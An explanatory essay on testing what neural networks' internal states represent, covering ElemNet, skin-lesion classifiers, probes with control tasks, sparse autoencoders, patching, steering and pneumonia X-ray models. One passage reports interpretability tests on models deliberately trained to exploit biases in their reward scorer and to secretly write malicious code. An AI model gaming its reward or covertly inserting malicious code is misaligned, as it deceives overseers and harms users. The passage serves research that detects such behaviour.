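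To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it pure elements and simple compounds and recorded the activations in layers 1, 2 and 8. They plotted only the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations varied most. In layer 1, elements from the same column of the periodic table tended to lie close together, and the alkali metals appeared in order from lithium to caesium. This pattern was weaker in layer 2 and had almost disappeared by layer 8.

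The compounds followed a different pattern. In layer 2, compounds like LiCl moved closer to compounds like CaS than to any others. The charges balance in both, since lithium gives up one electron and chlorine accepts one, while calcium gives up two and sulphur accepts two. Jha and colleagues suggested that early layers learn about single elements and later layers learn how elements interact, much as image networks build complex features from simple ones. They introduced this with the words "One possible explanation is", which Duede leaves out when he quotes them. But they also concluded, more boldly, that the activations demonstrate the power of networks to learn "essential domain knowledge". *Recent Advances and Applications of Deep Learning Methods in Materials Science* (2021) then reported without qualification that ElemNet had learned about chemical groups and charge balance on its own.

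The evidence is strongest for layer 1, where simple arithmetic explains the plot. With $x_i$ for the fraction of element $i$ and $w_i$ for the list of weights attached to that element, the activations are

$$h_1 = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{86} x_i w_i + b\Big)$$

For pure sodium, the sum in ElemNet's first layer reduces to sodium's list of weights. If sodium and potassium have similar activations, it is largely because training gave them similar weights, as one would expect of two metals that form similar compounds. Each list belongs to one element by design, so the first layer has parts with a clear meaning, as a regression does.

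The later layers are harder to interpret. Jha and colleagues removed all pure elements from the training data because their formation energy is zero by definition. The network therefore never trained on inputs like those in the plots of elements, which may be part of the reason the groups disappear by layer 8. The grouping by charge balance also has a simpler explanation. Balanced compounds should have lower formation energies, as Jha and colleagues point out, so a layer that tracked only the predicted energy would also group them together. To test whether the layer tracks charge balance or only energy, someone could check which compounds lie near balanced compounds with high energies and unbalanced ones with low energies.

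ElemNet's predictions are better evidence that it has picked up something about charge. Suppose each atom of a metal gives up $a$ electrons and each atom of a nonmetal accepts $b$. If $x$ is the fraction of metal atoms, the charges balance when

$$a x = b(1-x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The metal makes up 1/2 of the atoms in sodium chloride (NaCl), 2/3 in sodium oxide (Na₂O) and 2/5 in aluminium oxide (Al₂O₃). *XElemNet* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a later version of the network to predict the formation energies of 19 mixtures of every possible pair of elements. For alkali metals paired with elements like chlorine, the predicted energy was lowest at or near one half, as the formula implies. The network did worse with boron, wrongly predicting a positive formation energy for boron phosphide. Wang and colleagues blame this error on sparse and outdated training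 data. The network also predicted that KN₄ might be stable, although chemists do not recognise it as a stable compound.

The original ElemNet predicted that NaY₂F₇, which chemists had already made, would be stable. Its charges balance, since one sodium atom gives up one electron, two yttrium atoms give up three each, and seven fluorine atoms accept one each. But ElemNet also predicted that NaF₈ would be stable, although a sodium atom normally gives up only one electron. A chemist who understood charge balance would have rejected that prediction. The network has learned a regularity that often agrees with charge balance, but nobody has shown that any part of it represents charge balance. Wang and colleagues left the analysis of its activations for future work.

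A model can predict the formation energies of compounds well but predict poorly which ones are stable. A compound at −1.00 electronvolts per atom can break down if a mixture of other compounds with the same elements has a lower energy, such as −1.03. A typical prediction error of 0.05 could hide that difference. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) tested seven models on 85,014 compositions. Those that used composition alone predicted formation energies well but stability poorly.

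### Composing functions and composing concepts

Jha and colleagues' comparison with image networks relies on a popular account of how those networks work, in which early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers combine these into ears or fur, and the last layers combine those into animals. In 2018, the philosopher Cameron Buckner defended a version of this account for convolutional networks. Some of their layers detect patterns, and others keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the response to an edge stays much the same if the edge moves slightly. Repeating these steps produces states that are less and less affected by differences irrelevant to the category. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. According to Boge, Buckner thinks it produces something like concepts and explains why these networks succeed in so many fields.

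Duede objects that composing functions is not the same as composing concepts. Each layer of a network passes its result to the next, but this alone doesn't give the intermediate results a meaning. Suppose two diners each order a £5 main course and a £3 drink. One way to calculate the bill is to add 5 and 3 to get 8, the cost per person, and then double it. Another is to multiply 5 by 7 and add 1, which gives 36, then subtract 1, multiply by 2/7 and add 6. Both methods give £16, and they would still agree if the main course had a different price, but the 36 doesn't represent anything about the meal.

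So the existence of layers is no evidence that they contain concepts. But the 8 does stand for something, and Duede's objection doesn't show that a network's intermediate results are more like the 36 than the 8. Buckner could also reply that he relies on particular operations that discard irrelevant differences, as well as on layering. That reply would help with the skin classifier, which is convolutional, but not with ElemNet, whose layers are all fully connected.

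Some people support the layered account by comparing image networks with the visual cortex, where early cells respond to edges and later ones to more complex shapes. Duede thinks this similarity suggests, at most, that a network's internal states function like the brain's, which would make them functional representations. It doesn't follow that anyone can learn about skin disease by studying those states.

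### Pandas and gibbons

Duede also argues that networks don't reliably preserve the information they would need to build concepts out of simpler ones. His evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In one case, GoogLeNet, an earlier relative of the Inception network behind the skin classifier, recognised a photograph of a panda. After researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, the network classified the picture as a gibbon, with greater confidence than before.

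One way to make such noise is to change every number in the picture by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell\big)$$

A weighted sum shows how small changes to many inputs can add up. If a score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 150,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.001 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the score rises by 1.5. Deep networks often behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes are small.

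The panda's ears and eye patches are as visible after the noise is added as before. If the network had identified the panda only from states that tracked ears and patches as reliably as people do, the noise should have made little difference. Boge describes similar failures with simulated snow and fog. Heavier snow hides more of an object from people, but it does not generally cause the network to make more errors.

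These failures rule out the simplest version of the layered account, in which networks recognise things by the same parts people use, and as reliably as people do. A network could still have an internal state that tracks ears in ordinary photographs, since a representation can sometimes be wrong.

There is also some evidence that people and networks differ less than the panda example suggests. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, which Buckner discusses, people could often predict which wrong label a network would give an altered picture. Boge replies that these pictures were a selected subset and that the results don't explain the full range of failures.

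Ilyas and colleagues argued instead in 2019 that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to patterns that do predict the label in large collections of pictures but that tiny changes can destroy. If so, the noise might have removed a real sign of pandas that people cannot see, and the network did preserve useful information, though not the information a person would look for. Duede's argument is therefore a strong reason not to assume that a network's parts match human concepts, but it does little to rule out that they represent something.

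A doctor can apply the same reasoning to a model's score for a photograph of a mole. If a faint change to the photograph turns a high score into a low one, but the mole's border looks just as irregular, the border cannot be the whole reason for the first score.

### Content spread across many units

A network might represent borders by a pattern across many units, even if single units mean little. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Duede objects that if every unit helps to represent everything, no unit has stable content of its own.

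A network with two units shows both the strength of this reply and its limits. Let $b$ measure how ragged a mole's border is and $d$ how dark the mole is, and suppose the activations are

$$h_1 = b + d, \qquad h_2 = b - d$$

A value of 2 in the first unit could come from a ragged, pale mole ($b=2$, $d=0$), a smooth, dark one ($b=0$, $d=2$), or one that is moderately ragged and moderately dark ($b=d=1$). Nobody could say that this unit stands for the border. But adding or subtracting the two activations separates the features again:

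$$b = \frac{h_1+h_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{h_1-h_2}{2}$$

The representation can be broken into meaningful parts, but those parts are combinations of units, like the patches of particles in the lattice gas. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, proposes that language models carry content partly in such combinations, as directions in the space of activations. These combinations need not match human concepts one for one. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into recurring components, and found that most of the basic units of human meaning needed several components, usually more than six.

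Duede could fairly answer that a combination involving every unit in a layer is not a local part. But the doctor needs only some state that varies with the border, whatever the mole's colour, and that affects the score. That state doesn't have to be in one place.

A better reason for caution is that matching combinations of units are too easy to find. The last hidden layer of the skin classifier has 2,048 units. Given 1,000 photographs, some weighted sum of those units will almost always exactly reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, even random ones, because there are more weights than numbers. Finding a combination that matches border scores on those photographs would therefore prove very little without a test on new photographs.

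Not every unit in every network helps to represent everything. Boge describes work by Bau and colleagues, who found units in image networks that responded mainly to houses or to dogs. When they switched off units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures, trees disappeared from the pictures.

An even clearer case is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a damped pendulum from its past positions. For small swings, the motion follows

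$$\ddot{x} = -\frac{k}{m}x - \frac{c}{m}\dot{x}$$

Here $x$ is the position, $m$ the mass, $k$ the constant for the force that pulls the pendulum back and $c$ the constant for damping. The designers forced all the information about the past through a layer with only three units. Although the network received no physical concepts, after training one unit's activation followed $c$, another followed $k$, and the third hardly responded.

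SciNet shows that a network can have parts that represent separate aspects of its target. It doesn't refute Duede's claim about networks in general, because its designers built it to compress a simple system into a few numbers. A skin classifier, by contrast, has thousands of units, and its designers did nothing to make it represent borders separately from colours.

### Features without a human concept

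Boge suggests a middle position between the view that networks have concepts and the view that they only fit curves. He argues that they develop "functional concept proxies". Within some range of tasks, a proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in human reasoning, but outside that range it fails. He thinks a real concept is linked to other meaningful concepts, and that proxies lack some of those links. For example, some units in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge takes this as a sign that the network had learned which pixels go together but not what a bedroom contains. What ElemNet learned about charge fits his description well, since it works for sodium chloride and fails for NaF₈.

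His best evidence that such proxies contribute to success comes from particle physics. When an unstable particle decays into two others, physicists can calculate its mass $M$ from their energies $E$ and momenta $\mathbf{p}$. In units where the speed of light is 1,

$$M^2 = (E_1+E_2)^2 - \|\mathbf{p}_1+\mathbf{p}_2\|^2$$

If the two particles fly off in opposite directions with equal momentum and an energy of 50 each, the momenta cancel and the mass is 100. The mass can't be read from any single measurement. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data, then removed the information about mass by weighting the events so that every mass was equally common. In one of their two simulations, the network then did no better than guessing. In the other, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which the particles scattered.

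The network's success evidently depended on mass, although the experiment didn't identify any part that represented it. Boge accepts that we can have good reason to think a network has a proxy without finding the structure responsible. A network's use of mass could therefore be spread so widely across it that Duede would be right about its parts.

Boge is more worried about features that people have no name for. He recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer for cues. A network can also succeed by using a cue that happens to work in its data. But it might instead have found a real regularity that scientists don't yet have a concept for. Boge calls this possibility the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Iten and colleagues could interpret SciNet's units because they already knew which constants to plot them against. If a unit had tracked an unknown property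 of the pendulum, they would have had nothing to compare it with, and it might have looked meaningless.

This weakens any argument that part of a network represents nothing because nobody can interpret it. It doesn't show that uninterpretable parts usually represent something. Boge himself says that networks need not succeed in this way, and we need evidence to tell whether part of a particular network represents an unknown sign of disease or an artefact of the camera.

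### Reasons a doctor could give

A network cannot represent a difference between two things if it receives identical input for both. Titanium dioxide forms several kinds of crystal, including rutile and anatase. ElemNet receives the same 86 numbers for both, so its activations are the same in every layer and cannot represent the difference. *Cross-property deep transfer learning framework for enhanced predictive analytics*, which uses a later version of ElemNet, acknowledges that models based on composition alone have this limitation. Similarly, if two moles look identical in their photographs but only one has grown in the past month, a classifier that receives only the photographs cannot represent that difference. A patient who knows that her mole has grown can therefore object that the score doesn't account for the growth, without knowing anything about the network's internal states.

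The irregular border is different because the photograph shows it. Duede's arguments don't prove that the classifier lacks a state that tracks borders, but a doctor who gives the border as her reason needs evidence that the classifier has one. A state that tracked some unnamed feature might make the score more accurate, but the doctor could not tell the patient what the feature was, and the patient could not check her mole for it.

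## How claims about a network's internal states are tested

Researchers studying language models developed many of the methods for finding out what a network's internal states track and whether those states affect the output. The same ideas apply to networks that classify photographs.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

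- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The conditions come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. A layer of the skin classifier would meet the conditions for representing irregular borders if its activations differed between ragged and smooth moles, if the classifier used that difference to separate melanomas from moles, and if the layer could register a smooth mole as ragged, for instance when a hair lies across its edge.

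The conditions apply to activations across many photographs, because nobody can tell what the activations for one photograph indicate without knowing how they would differ for other moles.

### Probes

To find out whether a layer carries information about borders, a researcher can train a probe:

1. Run the classifier on photographs whose borders dermatologists have labelled ragged or smooth, and record the layer's activations $h$ for each one.
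2. Train a small model to predict the label from $h$, without changing the classifier.
3. Test the small model on photographs it did not see in training.

The simplest probe is linear:

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ and the offsets $b$ turn the activations into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Other probes have their own hidden layer, which lets them find more complicated patterns.

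Harding counts activations as carrying information about a property if someone can find a probe that predicts it well. The reasoning relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. With $Z$ for the label and $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, and a probe's expected loss cannot be lower. If half the moles have ragged borders, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the border.

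This standard is easy to meet, because the photograph itself contains information about the border. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a layer that loses no information from the input. A probe's success may therefore reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned.

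### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. They studied ELMo, a network that gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. From those numbers, their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb, applied to each word.

For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

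$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5. It could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy barely changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

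Suppose a researcher has four photographs of each of 100 moles, and 50 of the moles have ragged borders. She uses three photographs of each mole to train a probe to detect ragged borders, and it is 95% accurate on the fourth. She then tosses a coin for each mole and labels all four of its photographs "heads" or "tails". A second probe, trained and tested in the same way on these labels, is 92% accurate. The selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies, is 3 points, so the border probe may be recognising individual moles.

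She can check by testing both probes on moles that neither was trained on. The coin-toss probe's accuracy should fall to about 50%, because nothing in a new photograph indicates how the coin landed. If the border probe's accuracy falls to 60%, most of its original success came from recognising individual moles from its training data.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether low selectivity is always caused by the probe. Its probing method was 74.48% accurate on randomly assigned parts of speech and 19.80 points more accurate on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the methods compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. Using control tasks assumes that a probe learns the random labels by itself, but a layer that makes each word easy to recognise also makes those labels easier to learn. This fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that the same kind of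 probe was less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would repair a failed answer if copied into another run. States from early in the model's written reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

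In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks. They stress that researchers still need to consider carefully what conclusions the presence of information justifies.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

The earlier layer of two units, which mixes a mole's raggedness $b$ with its darkness $d$, can carry information that has no effect. Suppose the classifier's score depends on the units as follows:

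$$h_1 = b + d, \qquad h_2 = b - d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{2} = d$$

A probe can recover the border perfectly from the network's internal states even though the score depends only on darkness. A doctor who cited the border as the reason for the score would therefore be wrong.

A careless experiment could still suggest that the score depends on the mole's border. A mole with border value $b=2$ and darkness value $d=1$ produces activations of 3 and 1 and a score of 1. If a researcher notices that the first unit carries border information and sets it to zero, the score falls to $-0.5$. She might conclude that the border matters, but she has also changed the darkness information. To remove only the border information, she should subtract 2 from both activations, which gives 1 and $-1$ and leaves the score at 1.

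Harding's test for use is a causal intervention designed to avoid this mistake:

1. Train several probes for the border, and others for properties such as colour and size.
2. Change the activations so that every border probe becomes less certain.
3. Check that the predictions of the other probes stay nearly the same.
4. See whether the classifier's output gets worse in the way one would expect if it used the border.

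Using several border probes matters because nobody knows how the later layers extract information about the border. If a researcher removes only what one probe detects, the classifier may still extract that information in another way.

The fourth step requires the output to change in the way the claim predicts. Suppose a language model has to complete "the man with the children" with a verb, and a researcher tries to remove the model's information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probabilities for "is" and "are" go from 99% and 1% to 50% each, the model probably used that information. If the model switches to "was" with 99% confidence, the answer may be worse for the task, but the model still has the information that the subject is singular. The intervention has probably disturbed its information about tense instead.

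Researchers cannot check every other property, so they have to choose which ones to control for. Some of the properties a network uses may have no human name. If two properties almost always occur together, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent, so it helps to repeat the experiment on cases that have only one of the two.

### Patching and steering

Patching is a causal intervention that copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. For the skin classifier, a researcher could do it in four steps:

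1. Edit a photograph of a ragged mole so that the border is smooth but nothing else changes.
2. Run the classifier on both versions. Suppose the scores are 0.8 for the ragged mole and 0.3 for the smooth one.
3. Run it on the smooth version again, but replace part of a layer's activations with the corresponding activations from the ragged run.
4. Let the later layers calculate the score as usual.

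If the new score is 0.7, the patch has restored $(0.7-0.3)/(0.8-0.3)$, or 80%, of the difference. This shows that the patched part carries some difference between the two photographs and that the later layers respond to it. If smoothing the border also removed dark pixels, that difference may be darkness rather than raggedness.

In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's activations, replacing all of one layer's activations with those recorded on another input always produces the output for that other input. This happens whatever the layer represents, so researchers learn more from finding that replacing a small part of the layer has the same effect.

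Steering changes the activations by adding a direction $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A researcher could get a direction for borders by subtracting the average activations for smooth moles from the average for ragged ones. If adding this direction raises the melanoma score, the direction can affect the output. This is only limited evidence that the classifier uses borders, because adding a large multiple $\alpha$ of the direction can produce activations that no photograph would cause, and many directions change the score a little. Harding recommends comparing an intervention with random changes of the same size. If the border direction moves the score no further than random directions do, the result is poor evidence for that claim.

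### Testing whether a state can be wrong

To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a case the network gets wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT may be treating "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could change an internal state until the part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, while barely changing the outputs of other probes. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original state probably misrepresented the word.

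For the skin classifier, the equivalent would be a harmless mole that has a smooth border with a hair across it and receives a high melanoma score. A researcher would change the state that tracks borders until the probes classify the border as smooth. If the score falls, the state had probably represented the hair as a ragged border. But any intervention that lowers scores would improve the result for a harmless mole. The researcher should therefore also test melanomas whose ragged borders the state represents as smooth. Changing the state to represent those borders as ragged should raise the score.

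Some philosophers do not count the capacity to misrepresent among the conditions for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representing and misrepresenting do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for its purposes. Someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour might agree, but when a doctor is justifying a biopsy, it matters whether the state can be wrong about the border, because a patient cannot contest a reason if nothing could count as a mistake.

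### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring directions in a network's activations without any labels. Each one approximates the activations as a weighted sum of $m$ directions $d_j$:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The autoencoder calculates the weights $z_j$, which are never negative, from $h$. Training adjusts it to make two things small at once:

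$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big]$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero for any given input. Some newer designs instead fix how many of the $z_j$ can be above zero.

Suppose the activations are $(3, 4)$ and every direction has length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly from the two axes with weights of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. If it has a direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, it needs only one weight, 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours a separate direction for a combination that occurs often.

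Researchers usually call one of these directions a "feature", and it is active on an input when its weight is above zero. They name the feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. In early work on small language models, they found features that seemed to respond to DNA sequences and to legal terms. Nothing in the loss depends on whether a direction corresponds to DNA or law, or on whether the network uses it. The name is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, and researchers still need a causal intervention to test whether the network uses the direction.

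### Random networks and random features

If autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions of them with random weights.

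To score the features, Heap and colleagues had another language model describe each one from examples, then judge which marked words in a set of passages fitted the description. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scoring did detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell to nearly chance when a word was given different random numbers each time it appeared.

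One likely reason is that even a random network usually receives the same numbers whenever a word appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "waltzes", and a language model can easily describe it. The network did not learn this feature, even though the feature carries information about the text.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random networks. Features in later layers of the trained models depended less on single words, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas features in the random networks did not become more complex from layer to layer. The standard scores did not reflect this difference, so the study is stronger evidence against those scores than against the idea that trained networks have abstract features.

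Researchers also test whether autoencoders can recover known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations. Each activation consisted of 100 numbers, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

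They then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, but kept some parts random or close to their random starting values. These did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features predict a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
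| How precisely features let researchers edit one fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is a particular problem because people often treat successful interventions as proof that a feature belongs to the network. However, not all the baselines were completely random. In one, directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started, and what it learned within that range may explain some of its success. The comparison shows that passing these tests does not prove that a set of features is real, although individual features in it may be.

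A more practical test is to compare autoencoders with ordinary probes. If an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts, its features should help researchers detect those concepts better than a simple probe trained directly on the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) examined this over a range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Korznikov and colleagues cite that work, among several negative results, as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks. For a concept like the border, which dermatologists can label, a simple probe is the sensible place to start. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting features that nobody thought to label, but those suggestions then need their own tests.

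### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test it, they choose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change one variable, make the corresponding change to the activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output does.

A false claim can pass this test if the mapping is too flexible. Suppose a network calculates $ab + c$, and its first layer only copies the three inputs. A researcher claims that this layer already multiplies $a$ by $b$. If the mapping can do multiplication, it can compute the product $m = ab$ from the copies. With $a=1$, $b=2$ and $c=5$, the product is 2 and the output is 7. The researcher changes $m$ to 12 and keeps $b$ and $c$ the same, so the mapping changes the copy of $a$ to 6. The later layers then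 calculate $6 \times 2 + 5 = 17$, which matches the claimed algorithm's result, $12 + 5$.

The first layer passes the test without multiplying anything, because the mapping does the multiplication. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible mappings can match almost any network to any algorithm. A match therefore means little unless researchers restrict the mapping.

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which cannot multiply $a$ by $b$. This blocks the trick, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Harding finds some evidence for that assumption but treats it as open to revision. If a network stores information about borders nonlinearly, a linear mapping may miss it. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by applying the same kind of mapping to a random network. If the mapping matches the random network to the algorithm just as well, the match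 is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those whose steps also match the network's internal steps. A mapping between the two sets of steps can make them appear to match when they don't.

### Words a model is ready to say

Some of the strongest evidence that internal states do what researchers claim comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, averaged over many positions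 and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output.

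When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens's word lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens is not trained on labels, so it cannot succeed by memorising them. It could still produce words that sound meaningful but are unrelated to how the model works, so the causal tests are still needed.

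In one kind of test, researchers patch the network's internal state. Each word has its own direction, and they can swap how strongly the state points along two of these directions while leaving the rest of it unchanged. They also suppressed all the states that the lens identifies. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. This selective loss is better evidence that the model uses those states than a general drop in performance would be.

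Researchers tested the lens on two models deliberately trained to behave badly, so they already knew what it should find. One model tried to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

If a model reasons using states that could lead it to say certain words, training what it would say in one situation should change how it acts in another. Gurnee and colleagues also tested this surprising prediction, by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the original situations without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new states reversed most of the improvement. This result would be hard to explain if the model didn't use the information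 in those states.

The method finds only concepts that match a single token, usually a word or part of a word, unless researchers extend it. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete. They were also studying their own company's models. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give an outside view in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, whose report changed partly in response to their questions.

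These results support claims about words and concepts in particular language models. They don't show that a skin classifier has a state for ragged borders, especially since it has no vocabulary for the lens to use. But they illustrate how good evidence can combine a reading of a state, interventions with specific effects, and a prediction that could have failed.

### From the network to the disease

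Even if every test shows that the skin classifier uses a state that tracks ragged borders, the doctor can say only that the border affected the score, and she must first check that it did for this mole. The classifier could depend heavily on borders because its training photographs included too many melanomas of one type, so its reliance on borders doesn't show how the disease works.

The same limit applies to a language model that reads a protein's sequence. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the lens showed the model identifying the protein's biological function. That reading describes what the model inferred, and a biochemist would still have to test the protein to check whether the inference is correct.

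The table shows what a positive result can support for each of the four claims about the skin classifier. It includes checks on labels, new cases and skin, because tests of internal states can't replace those checks.

| Test | The output stands for a diagnosis | The network is a usable stand-in for skin disease | A state carries border information and the network uses it | The state shows how the disease works |
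|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking what the training labels record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Measuring accuracy on new cases | No | Yes, for similar cases | No | No |
| Probe with control tasks | No | No | Information only | No |
| Sparse autoencoder feature that beats random baselines | No | No | Suggests information, not use | No |
| Steering | No | No | Shows only that the state can affect the output | No |
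| Patching or removing information, with other properties controlled | No | No | Yes, for the inputs tested | No |
| Correcting a state on cases the network gets wrong | No | No | Yes, and shows that the state can be wrong | No |
| Studying the skin itself | No | No | No | Yes, if the network's state also passes the tests for information and use |

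## Overstated claims in clinical decisions

When researchers write that a model detects pneumonia, they usually mean that its scores agreed with the labels on a test set. A doctor may take the claim to mean that the model found signs of pneumonia in a particular patient's lungs, although she typically gets only a score and perhaps a saliency map.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks trained at one hospital system would work at another. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.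 The networks therefore learned to predict what a radiologist would write, whereas doctors diagnose pneumonia from the X-ray and the patient's symptoms.

One network, trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. This means it scored a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it about 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. More surprisingly, it also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

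The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores everything else. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that do. Counting ties as half, the rule has

$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

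With the hospitals' overall rates, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind. Anyone who knew which hospital each X-ray came from could therefore have matched most of the network's apparent skill on the combined test.

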